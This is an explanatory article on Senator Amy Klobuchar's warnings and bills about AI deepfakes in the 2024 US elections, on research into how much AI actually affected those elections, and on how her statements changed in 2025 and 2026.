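# Amy Klobuchar on AI's impact on the 2024 US elections

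## Klobuchar's warnings and bills before the 2024 elections

Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic US senator from Minnesota, warned in 2023 and 2024 that artificial intelligence could badly damage the 2024 US elections. She sponsored three bills to prevent this, but Congress passed none of them before the vote. She is a former county prosecutor who on 3 November 2026 became the first woman elected governor of Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota political trailblazer, will be state’s first female governor* (2026).

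Klobuchar chaired the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration in the 2023–2024 Congress. The committee's jurisdiction includes federal law on elections and campaign finance, as its senior Republican, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, noted at a hearing on 27 September 2023 (Senate Rules Committee, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023, transcript). As chair, Klobuchar could hold hearings on AI and elections and bring her own bills to a committee vote. Ahead of the 2020 election, she and the Republican John McCain had tried to pass the Honest Ads Act, which would have applied the disclosure rules for political ads on television, radio and in print to those online.

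A *deepfake* is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Klobuchar's usual example was a 2023 video in which a fake version of Massachusetts Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Republicans should not vote. *Synthetic media* is a wider category that covers any image, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. A *cheap fake* misleads without AI, by cutting, slowing, relabelling or staging footage. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, told the September hearing that cheap fakes are "inexpensive and effective enough" for most people who want to mislead voters.

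### Four meanings of "AI affected the election"

An *outcome effect* is a change in who wins or how many people vote, as when a cloned voice on the phone persuades enough of a candidate's supporters to stay home. *Voter deception* occurs when a fake makes some voters believe something false, whether or not the result changes, as when someone watches a few seconds of a cloned Kamala Harris and believes she said those words. *Loss of trust* means that people doubt real recordings or valid election results because they know fakes exist, as when a politician caught on tape calls the tape a deepfake and supporters agree. *Injury to the person depicted* is harm to someone's reputation or privacy, which a fabricated video can cause a candidate even if she wins by a wide margin.

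Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another. For example, a fake that fools five thousand people in a state decided by half a million votes has deceived voters without changing who won, and a fake that nobody believes may still humiliate its subject.

### What Klobuchar warned of

Most of her warnings were about voter deception. At the September 2023 hearing she said that people "are not going to be able to distinguish" a real candidate from an imitation. A week later, in an Associated Press interview, she imagined fake candidates in a presidential race and asked, "How are you ever going to know the difference?" (O'Brien, 2023, *Amy Klobuchar just put Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on notice*). On 31 July 2024 she told the Senate that "AI has the potential to turbocharge the spread of disinformation and deceive voters" (*Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770*, Congressional Record,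 2024), repeating a line she had used in committee that May.

Klobuchar offered thin evidence that fake videos had deceived viewers. She said that nearly 200,000 users had seen the Warren video in a week. In a floor speech on 24 September 2024, published in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence*, she cited reports that a clip with a cloned Harris voice had drawn more than 130 million views in four days. These figures do not show how many viewers believed what they heard, and her evidence for that was that people had said "wow" to her about such clips. She conceded that the Harris clip was arguably satire and that someone who watched all of it might realise the voice was not Harris's, but she worried about people who see only a snippet.

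Klobuchar came closest to saying that AI would change an election result when she spoke in September 2023 of people who would use it to "upend our elections", and in July 2024 of its potential to do so. "Upend" could mean a changed result, a chaotic polling day or neither. Her most concrete example concerned turnout. She had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write a tweet about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address that does not exist there. Such errors are a real hazard, but a ban on fake videos of candidates would not prevent a chatbot's mistakes in text. She did not name a contest that AI would decide or estimate how many votes it would move in any of these four appearances.

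In her speeches, Klobuchar described trust mainly as something to preserve. In July she wanted to "protect public trust and faith in our democracy", and in September 2024 she asked for rules to "uphold trust and faith in our election". She also warned that foreign governments, including Russia, sometimes interfere "just to create chaos". Others explained the loss of trust more fully. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, described the "liar's dividend" to her committee in 2023, saying that the mere existence of AI invites "undeserved suspicion of messages that are actually true".

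Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, used the starkest language about trust, while Klobuchar made narrower claims. Readers can easily credit his words to her because the two often spoke on the same occasions. At the 2023 hearing, Schumer said that AI could "jaundice, even totally discredit, our elections as early as next year". He repeated the thought on the Senate floor on 31 July 2024, just before Klobuchar spoke, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

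Klobuchar could speak from experience about the harm fake images do to the people they depict. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing in April 2024, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), she described a photograph of a 2022 rally at which she stood in the background. After two police officers and a paramedic were killed in Burnsville, Minnesota, someone circled her in red, put "Defund the Police" signs into the hands of the people around her and circulated the picture. X and Meta labelled it as altered, and it took about a day to get it taken down. "That is actually not AI," she told the subcommittee, and her bills would therefore not have covered it. In July she returned to the harm to the person depicted, saying that her candidate deepfake bill would let "the defamed candidate" sue.

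### Predictions and possibilities

Some of these statements were predictions. In September 2023 Klobuchar said that with AI, disinformation "will quickly grow in quantity and quality". In *Sen. Amy Klobuchar wants to ban deceptive AI in elections*, a May 2024 Axios interview by Ashley Gold, she said she expected "the biggest abuse of this" in the fall. On 31 July she said that "this is just the beginning", since the general election campaign had not properly started. On 24 September she said she hoped things would not be "as bad as I think it is going to be through October", but that she already saw signs that they were.

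These warnings all concern how many fakes would circulate, how good they would be and when they would appear. A monthly count of election deepfakes would be a fair but rough test, because she never said how many would count as "bad".

Her best-known warnings are harder to test because they are only about what might happen. She used the phrase "has the potential to turbocharge", and on 24 September she said that "we could possibly see the worst of the worst". In October 2023, she and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York warned in a letter to Meta and X that a lack of transparency about AI in political ads "could lead to a dangerous deluge" of misinformation. A quiet election would not refute any of these warnings. Her claim that voters would be unable to tell real from fake is easier to test because she phrased it as a prediction, though experiments on viewers would settle it better than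 election returns.

She did not predict in any of these appearances that AI would change an election result, so a finding that it changed none in 2024 would not contradict her forecasts. A finding that few deepfakes circulated that October would count against them.

Klobuchar also overstated how much the experts agreed. She told the Senate in July that "all of our witnesses from both parties agreed that this was a threat". In September 2023, she had asked the witnesses only whether there was "at least a risk", and they nodded. One of them, Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, had just testified that there was "no indication that deepfakes pose a serious risk of materially misleading voters". She made a clearer error on 24 September 2024, when she said that the robocall imitating President Biden before the New Hampshire primary was a magician's own voice and not AI.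 The magician had made it with voice-cloning software.

### The three bills

Klobuchar wanted to ban the worst fakes and put labels on other AI-made ads. Amy Klobuchar's Senate office described the resulting bills in May 2024:

- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770), which she introduced in September 2023 with the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and others, would have banned deceptive AI media of federal candidates in political ads.
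- The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875), which she introduced in March 2024 with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski, would have required disclaimers on political ads substantially made with AI.
- The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897), which she introduced the same month with the Maine Republican Susan Collins, would have had the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

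The Rules Committee voted on all three bills on 15 May 2024. It passed the guidelines bill 11–0 and the other two 9–2, according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024). The 9–2 tally understates the opposition to those two bills. Six Republicans were absent, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and Zachary Roth reported in *With GOP opposed, U.S. Senate panel advances bills to combat AI in elections* (2024) that some absent members had sent "no" votes by proxy, which the official tally leaves out. No Republican on the committee voted for either bill. Hawley, Murkowski and Collins, whose support made the bills bipartisan, were not on the committee.

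Fischer told the committee that she shared the concern about AI but found the two bills "over-inclusive". She said they would "sweep in previously unregulated speech that goes beyond deepfakes" and "federalize" a matter that belonged to the states. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader and also a committee member, made the free speech objection more bluntly in remarks for the record (McConnell's Senate office, *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech*, 2024). He granted that some concerns about deepfakes were valid, but said the bills followed a familiar playbook in which "the first response is to limit political speech".

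On 31 July, fewer than 100 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and then the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a recorded vote but that a single senator can stop by objecting. Fischer objected both times. She said the ban recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic election bill. She also said it was broad enough to cover ads made with ordinary image and video editing programs, and that its vague terms would chill protected speech. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she said the disclaimer bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and another failed disclosure bill, the DISCLOSE Act, and called it "an already failed proposal". Klobuchar did not ask for a floor vote on the guidelines bill that day, although it was the one Fischer supported.

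Klobuchar answered the criticism that the ban was too broad partly by pointing to her allies. She said that Hawley, the lead Republican on the ban, would not put his name to anything radical, and that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. She answered the complaint about federal overreach by saying that the bills governed only federal elections and left states to write rules for their own. She noted that 18 states had already done so, including Republican-led Texas, Florida and Mississippi. She defended disclaimers by saying that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws.

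Klobuchar answered objections to the disclaimer bill better than objections to the ban. Chilson had warned in 2023 that a broad labelling rule would put a disclaimer on nearly every ad, because AI is in every phone camera and editing program. Cohn had said that labelling everything would not inform voters. Klobuchar called the question of what disclaimers should cover the most "eye opening" part of that hearing, and the bill she introduced six months later exempted cropping, colour editing and other minor changes.

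Fischer's complaint about the ban had some merit. Klobuchar had told the Associated Press that the proposed rules would probably also prohibit a Republican National Committee ad from April 2023, which used realistic AI images of boarded-up shops and military patrols to depict a second Biden term. Those scenes were synthetic media, but they did not attribute invented words to a candidate. If she was right about the ad, the ban covered more than the deepfakes of candidates she usually cited. Neither senator returned on the floor to Cohn's opposite objection, that a law aimed only at AI leaves out equally deceptive cheap fakes.

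Issue One, a group that had backed both bills, urged the Senate to take them up again before November. Klobuchar tried to keep the bills under consideration in her speech of 24 September, but she did not make a new request to pass them. She acknowledged that the Senate could not act while working on the budget, hoped for action by the end of the year, and said that for the time being the country would have to rely on the platforms to remove fakes.

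None of the three bills became law in that Congress. The guidelines bill would also have required a report to Congress by 5 November 2025 on the use of AI in the 2024 election, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee*.

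## What researchers found about AI in the 2024 elections

Nearly every researcher who looked back at the 2024 elections concluded that AI did less damage than forecasters had feared. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a broad review of the evidence, Simon and Altay (2025) described this as the consensus among journalists and experts by early 2025. Most of the evidence for this view comes from counts of AI content, which measure how common fakes were but not whether they changed a result, deceived voters, weakened trust or hurt the people they depicted.

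### Counts of AI content

For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. They found no apparent intent to deceive in 39 cases, which included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. For the 39 deceptive cases, four of which were financial scams, they estimated that hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case.

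The cost estimate supports only the claim that people who wanted to deceive voters in 2024 did not need AI. It does not show whether the fakes worked. A few hundred dollars is also a real obstacle for hobbyists who post fakes. Stockwell (2025), in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a UK parliamentary committee that cheap AI tools had widened the range of people spreading falsehoods to include influencers and ordinary voters. Kapoor and Narayanan found the total of 78 surprisingly low and acknowledged that the database might have many gaps, though a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries.

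In *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, the News Literacy Project, a US education nonprofit, catalogued 941 pieces of false content about the US election, whether or not they involved AI, and found AI in 6% of them. The most common single tactic, used in 147 items, was asserting something false without evidence. Just before the vote, in advice to voters titled *Experts*, the project reported that about 44% of its examples used "tricks of context", such as a real photograph with a false caption. Drawing on the same project, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content.

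Researchers at New York University tried to build a fuller archive and ended up with 71 examples. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) explained why in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. They had asked political consultants to submit AI-made material and received very little. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's ad libraries by eye for a small grey label reading "digitally created", because the downloadable data did not include it. The researchers concluded that the data were too thin to support either verdict, and they listed "political misinformation is not an AI problem", Kapoor and Narayanan's subtitle, among the claims that went too far. Their criticism is fair on prevalence, because a list assembled by hand from news reports and visible labels will miss fakes that nobody reported or labelled.

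Fakes are also easy to misclassify. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED had listed a video as AI when it used a hired actor. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, a review by a free-market think tank, describes a video of ballots being destroyed in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, as a deepfake, but it was probably a cheap fake. In *'Not the AI election'*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) reported that a Russian network had used staged scenes in its videos about voting in Pennsylvania and Georgia.

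Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, worked at a much larger scale and got a higher figure for images. They counted all synthetic media in a large set of posts about the US election. A tenth of the accounts that spread AI images were responsible for 80% of them. The heaviest spreaders were more likely to be paying subscribers, to lean right and to show signs of automation. Simon and Altay gathered further counts from other countries, and the shares vary with what each team counted:

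| Material | Place | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Election images on X (Chen and colleagues) | United States | about 12% |
| Election texts on X (Chen and colleagues) | United States | 1.4% |
| 941 false items (News Literacy Project) | United States | 6% |
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages (Simon and Altay) | India | about 1% |
| Items examined by fact-checkers (Simon and Altay) | Bangladesh | 1.9% |
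| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms (Tuquero) | Worldwide | under 1% |

Meta compared AI content about elections, politics and social topics with all fact-checked misinformation, so AI's share of political falsehoods alone may have been higher than the company's figure.

None of these percentages measures persuasion. A catalogue has one entry for a fake that forty people saw and one for the widely viewed Harris clip that Klobuchar cited. The AI items, 6% of the entries, could account for most of the deception if their audiences were much larger than those of the other items, or almost none if their audiences were much smaller. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of AI images in the US campaign, offers a partial check. It found that AI images were associated with less user engagement, though engagement was slightly higher when the image was a meme. But likes and comments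 are a sign of attention, and people also comment on things they do not believe.

### The Biden robocall

The best-documented attempt to use AI to keep Americans from voting came in January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, reconstructed it in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). On Saturday 20 January, Steve Kramer, a veteran political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician. The magician ran it through voice-cloning software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. According to Tuquero, the magician said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. In the audio, a clone of Joe Biden's voice used his catchphrase "malarkey" and told Democrats, "It's important that you save your vote for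 the November election."

Kramer had asked a calling company for about 25,000 calls. On Sunday evening, two days before the vote, it placed 9,581. Kramer had the caller ID show the number of a former state Democratic chair who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name, since Biden was not on the ballot. By about eight o'clock, the former chair had received 11 calls from strangers. When the former chair called one of them back, a woman said she had received a call from President Biden. She may have believed this or only been describing the call, but her remark is rare direct evidence of how a recipient understood the message.

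The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying the caller ID, which would have been illegal with a human impersonator too. The commission set the fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls that investigators verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The law required it to prove that Kramer intended to defraud or cause harm, but not that the calls kept anyone home. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls onto the phone network, separately agreed to pay $1 million.

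New Hampshire also charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI and called the robocall "my one good deed this year". His defence argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. It also argued that he had impersonated no candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there. A jury could accept all of this and still think that the call had misled people. The magician told investigators and reporters that Kramer had said the call could not be traced and had asked him to delete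 their emails, which fits poorly with Kramer's claim that he meant to warn the public. Kramer admitted his role only after the magician had gone public. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

Kramer denied that the call had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, according to Fortune (2024). But Biden could have lost hundreds of votes to the call and still won easily. If one call in ten had kept someone at home, he would have lost fewer than 1,000 votes. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that the call had much effect, since a listener would have to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. But campaigns often send recorded messages, so a listener needed only to believe that Biden had recorded this one.

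Tuquero wrote that the robocall stood out partly "because it wasn't repeated". It had cost almost nothing and drawn national coverage, so imitators seemed likely. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero there was no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. His observation is evidence against Klobuchar's forecast that the worst abuse would come in the fall.

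Would-be imitators may have thought such calls achieved little, or they may have feared the consequences. Within weeks of the robocall, the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls covered AI clones. That May, it proposed the fine and New Hampshire announced the charges. Schiff believed that bans, detection tools and public awareness had all mattered. R Street was more sceptical about the state laws on election deepfakes. It found no documented case of enforcement and no clear evidence that unlabelled deepfakes were rarer in states that had restricted them. If fear of punishment did stop imitators, the scarcity of such calls in 2024 is weak evidence that they are harmless. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) listed attempts to reduce turnout among the misuses of AI in 2025 elections.

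### Deceived voters, lost trust and injured people

Schiff also gave the most quoted evidence for the opposing view, telling Tuquero that people had used deepfakes to "seemingly quite effectively stir partisan animus" and to cement false ideas about candidates. He and his colleagues run a database of political deepfakes, which they introduced in Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. According to Brennen and colleagues, the database held just under 500 examples going back to 2017. Satire was the most common purpose, followed by reputational harm and then entertainment.

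The remark about animus is an informed judgement by someone who has examined hundreds of fakes. He was right to say "seemingly", because a catalogue of fakes and their purposes does not record how viewers felt before and after seeing them. The remark is closest to a claim about voter deception, but a cartoonish image of Harris as a communist could make viewers angrier at her without making them believe anything new.

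The security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found only 16 viral fakes in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. It found "far higher" but still moderate volumes in the US campaign, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the centre's final report. To find out whom the fakes had reached, the centre commissioned an analysis of how three of the best-known ones had spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris parody all belonged to prominent people with right-leaning views, and the parody peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Four of the ten most influential accounts that amplified it belonged to news or fact-checking organisations, and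 the media coverage clearly reported it as fake.

The Turing researchers inferred that such fakes "more likely consolidated pre-existing beliefs" than won over undecided voters. This is plausible, but the politics of ten large accounts may not match the politics of everyone who saw their posts. The same summary mentions a survey in which 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. Simon and Altay give a good reason to discount such answers: studies that ask people how persuasive they find a message report much larger effects than studies that measure whether attitudes changed.

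The evidence on trust is more mixed. In evidence to Parliament, Stockwell described internet users who could no longer tell whether election material was authentic. In the United States, some people claimed that Biden's televised address on leaving the race was fake. Trump falsely said that a photographed crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments on a pornography forum that CNN had traced to him. These were attempts to exploit the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay found no systematic research showing that the tactic had succeeded widely.

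The share of voters who thought the election had been run well rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024, as R Street noted, mostly because Republicans regained faith after their candidate won. AI therefore did not cause a general collapse in confidence, though a rise that large could hide a smaller loss caused by AI. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, described a vaguer kind of damage in Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, an NPR report. He spoke of a polluted information environment in which "people just started to give up".

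Some of the worry may have come from news coverage of AI. Yan and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults for *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (2025), and four in five expressed some worry about AI's role in election misinformation. People who consumed more news, especially on television, tended to worry more, while having used AI tools was not associated with worry. The survey cannot establish that the news caused the worry, since anxious people may also watch more news.

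Injury to the people depicted is the easiest of these harms to establish because it does not depend on what voters believed. Stockwell reported that people had made deepfake pornography of female British politicians, many of whom described feeling distressed and "sick". He feared that more such cases would deter women from standing for office. Kapoor and Narayanan called non-consensual images and the liar's dividend real dangers but treated both as outside their subject, so their finding that half of the uses were not deceptive is no reassurance about either.

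### Whether AI changed a result

None of these researchers found evidence that AI had changed who won, but they worded their conclusions differently. The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, based on about 42 weeks of data, found "no evidence" of harm to the process or the outcome of the US election. R Street found no sign of a widespread effect but thought some people had probably been fooled. Stockwell wrote of "no conclusive evidence". Farid answered "No" to the question of whether AI fakes had changed the outcome, but he thought they had affected people's thinking.

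To detect a small effect on votes, a researcher would need to know who saw a fake and how those people would otherwise have voted. Social media companies have cut back access to data that might show who saw a fake, as Brennen and colleagues complained. Failing to find an effect under these conditions is therefore weak evidence against a small one.

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the change would have shown up in gaps between polls and results or in odd patterns of voter engagement, even with poor data. They also cite older research on campaigning. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in US general elections at zero. In another experiment, a campaign showed more than 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. A crude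 fake on X probably has even less effect than these well-funded professional efforts. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" but not subtler ones.

This argument is convincing for the presidential result but weaker for false information about how to vote. A person who hears that voting in the primary will use up their November vote can stay home without changing their mind about any candidate, and experiments on candidate choice do not measure that effect. The argument is also less certain for small local races. Stockwell warned that fewer fact-checkers watch these races and that voters may be more open-minded about the candidates, and the New York University team did find AI in county and state campaigns. Schiff limited his conclusion to "at least the presidential election".

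Some findings from the worldwide studies probably apply to the United States better than others. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates should apply, because editing software and voice actors are available in most places. So should their argument that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it, which they thought applied best to polarised, close races between parties with similar resources. Their even split between deceptive and other uses is less likely to apply, since the 78 cases include Venezuelan journalists who used AI presenters to avoid reprisals and an Indonesian campaign that softened a former general's image with cartoons. The Turing Institute found that viral AI disinformation was more common in the US campaign than in earlier elections, which is another reason not to apply low counts from India or Europe to the United States.

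Research published in 2025 added detail to the early findings but did not overturn them. Chen and colleagues showed that synthetic images were fairly common on X and that a small group spread most of them, but they did not measure votes. Stockwell's later report described AI disinformation in the 2025 elections that was more sophisticated and harder to debunk, so the 2024 counts may already understate what newer tools can do.

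## What Klobuchar said after the elections

Klobuchar does not appear to have said publicly how much AI affected the 2024 elections. In her op-eds, interviews, hearing remarks and bill announcements from 2025 and 2026, she did not estimate how many votes fakes had changed or how many voters they had deceived. She also did not respond to the researchers who found less damage than forecasters had feared, so it is unknown whether she agreed with them or thought the question made any difference to her bills.

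Another Democratic senator, Mark Warner of Virginia, did address it when he wrote to social media and AI companies about manipulated media on 16 March 2026. MeriTalk reported that he noted the techniques Russia-based actors used in 2024 had made no noticeable difference to election outcomes. He still wanted the companies to act before the 2026 midterms, because generative AI had improved so much since. In the copy to Adobe, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published, he described voluntary industry pledges and state laws as "some of the only meaningful interventions" available. Warner conceded only that Russian operations had no visible effect on outcomes, which does not rule out that voters were deceived or that domestic fakes had an effect. But his letter shows that a supporter of regulation could make that concession about 2024 and keep asking for new rules.

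### Statements in 2025 and 2026

On 31 March 2025 Klobuchar reintroduced her bill to ban deceptive AI media of federal candidates as *S. 1213* (2025). *Senator Collins, Bipartisan Group Introduce Bill to Ban Deceptive AI-Generated Content*, an announcement from Senator Collins's office, quotes Collins arguing that voters must not be "manipulated by purposely misleading AI-generated content". The announcement mentions 2024 only in noting that the Election Assistance Commission had let election offices spend federal money on countering AI disinformation. This precaution doesn't show how much disinformation voters encountered.

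The following month Klobuchar joined Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Thom Tillis of North Carolina in reintroducing the NO FAKES Act. Her office said the bill would give each person a property right in AI replicas of their voice and likeness, make people who produce unauthorised replicas liable, and let victims have platforms take them down. Klobuchar's statement was about harm to people whom deepfakes copy "in ads, images, music, and videos without their consent" and did not mention elections.

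Klobuchar explicitly set the election question aside on 21 May 2025, at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on deepfakes. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that the hearing largely focused on the NO FAKES Act. Klobuchar talked about musicians' livelihoods, privacy and scammers who clone voices. Her state director's husband had received a call from a fake version of his Marine son asking for money, and the family recognized the scam only because the son could not have phoned from his deployment. She said in her opening statement that she was always concerned about AI's effect on democracy, but that this was "for a different day and in a different committee", according to *Klobuchar Opening Remarks and Questions at Judiciary Subcommittee on AI-Generated Deepfakes*, from her Senate office. An effect on democracy could mean deceived voters, lost trust or a changed result, and she did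 not claim that any of these had happened in 2024.

In July she, Collins and the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly reintroduced the bill to give election offices voluntary guidelines on AI. "We know that AI is being used to spread disinformation about voting," she said in *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*, a release from her office. In that statement she did not say how many people believed the disinformation or stayed home because of it.

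The fake that Klobuchar has described at most length appeared soon afterwards and did not concern an election. On 30 July 2025 she and Blackburn led a hearing on data privacy. Someone added a cloned voice to footage of her there, making her appear to make vulgar remarks about a jeans advertisement featuring the actress Sydney Sweeney and insult the looks of Democrats. Klobuchar described the incident in *What I Didn't Say About Sydney Sweeney* (2025), published in the New York Times on 20 August.

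She had asked the platforms to remove the video or at least label it. TikTok took it down and Meta labelled it as AI. X did neither, although its own policy prohibited manipulated media likely to cause widespread confusion. It told her to try for a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate, but would not help her add one. Klobuchar told the Minnesota radio station WCCO that the video got more than 1.5 million views on X (*Sen. Amy Klobuchar, one of Washington's harshest AI critics*). Elon Musk, who owns X, had already sued Minnesota's attorney general in April over the state's own deepfake law, according to CBS News' *Sen. Klobuchar warns of AI's dangers after Sydney Sweeney "deepfake" video surfaces*.

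Klobuchar wrote that some viewers "clearly thought it was real", though she did not say how she knew. She did not treat her own case as the worst. In the long extract her office published as *ICYMI*, she cited an impostor who had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contact at least three foreign ministers. She also cited a Maryland school principal who was placed on leave over a cloned recording of racist remarks, and she imagined a fake bank chief causing a bank run and a fake president starting a war. None of these examples involved an election. She wrote that there was "no way to quantify the chaos" that might come without new laws, but this was about the future and did not address whether anyone could measure what happened in 2024.

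She did connect the video to democracy in the WCCO interview. She said that even when people think a video is fake, "it alters their image of who you are", and that this was "really bad for our democracy". In this account, the harm to one politician becomes a political harm because it changes voters' opinions of that person. Before the elections, she had stressed a different concern, that voters would be unable to tell a fake from the real candidate.

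Later in 2025, Klobuchar returned to her earlier concern about AI content in campaigns. In a statement for NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared*, she asked for "rules of the road" for such content and a ban on deepfakes of candidates. NOTUS had also asked whether her office had, since the summer, prepared an emergency plan for viral deepfakes, but she did not answer that question in the statement.

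In her second New York Times op-ed of the year, published in December, Klobuchar defended state AI laws against an executive order that President Trump was about to sign. She wrote that Americans were already familiar with AI's "darker side", and listed stolen voices and likenesses, scams against older people, political attack videos that might or might not show the real candidate, and the suicides of children who had turned to chatbots. The full text is in another *ICYMI* release from her office. Of her later statements, the op-ed is the closest to a claim about past elections, because she treats deceptive political videos as something voters have already seen. But she named no video, gave no year and did not say how many voters the videos had fooled.

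That month she also introduced a bill with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, that would ban using AI to impersonate anyone with intent to defraud. In May 2026 she and her allies introduced a revised NO FAKES Act. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, repeats Klobuchar's April 2025 quotation word for word.

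### Whether she changed her case

After the 2024 elections, Klobuchar repeated things she had said about elections before them. Her quotation on the guidelines bill in July 2025 was word for word the one her office had released in March 2024, when it announced the first version, and Collins's quotation was also unchanged. Klobuchar's statement to NOTUS reused a phrase from another March 2024 release, from Senator Murkowski's office, in which she had called for election guardrails "so that people know if what they are seeing is real". This repetition gives little support to the idea that she moved from elections to scams and stolen likenesses because the 2024 elections had failed to bear out her warnings.

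This repetition is weaker evidence of a settled conviction than it looks. The NO FAKES quotations show that Klobuchar's statements on other subjects were reused too, so the repeated sentence may reflect only how Senate offices produce press releases. She first said "we know" about seven months before the November vote, so the sentence cannot be a judgement on how the vote went. The March 2024 release also mentioned a recent example, the robocall imitating President Biden that had gone out two months earlier. The July 2025 release kept the sentence but dropped the robocall and gave no newer example.

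But Klobuchar gave elections less of her attention. By the end of 2025 she had spoken at greater length about scams, artists, privacy and the right to one's own likeness. *Klobuchar, Capito Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, the announcement of the fraud bill, lists her recent work on AI, including the guidelines bill and both op-eds. It leaves out the ban on candidate deepfakes, her main proposal in 2023 and 2024. The omission may be an accident of one press release, but it fits a year in which the ban was no longer central to her argument.

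Losing the Rules Committee chair explains much of this. After Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, the chair went to McConnell, who had attacked her bills as limits on political speech. The new version of the ban went to his committee. Klobuchar was now the senior Democrat on the Judiciary subcommittee that covers privacy and technology, where the NO FAKES Act was a natural subject, so her remark about "a different committee" was literally true.

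Two days before the May hearing, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Klobuchar had written with the Texas Republican Ted Cruz. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether authentic or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Klobuchar had raised the bill with Trump and the first lady at the inaugural lunch, and she credited the first lady with helping it through the House. At the hearing, Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, urged Congress to extend the same model to other deepfakes through the NO FAKES Act. Klobuchar had an obvious reason to try for another takedown law after passing one with Republican support, particularly since no Republican on the Rules Committee had voted for her election ban.

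The Sweeney video explains less. It gave her a vivid story and a grievance against X, but she had reintroduced the NO FAKES Act three months before the video was made. According to Lima-Strong, that bill began as a discussion draft in 2023. Klobuchar had been telling colleagues about a doctored photograph of herself since at least April 2024.

The quiet election may also have played a part, since it made an urgent ban harder to win support for. But she never said so, and the other explanations are sufficient without it. On the available evidence, she kept her argument about elections and made it part of a broader one.

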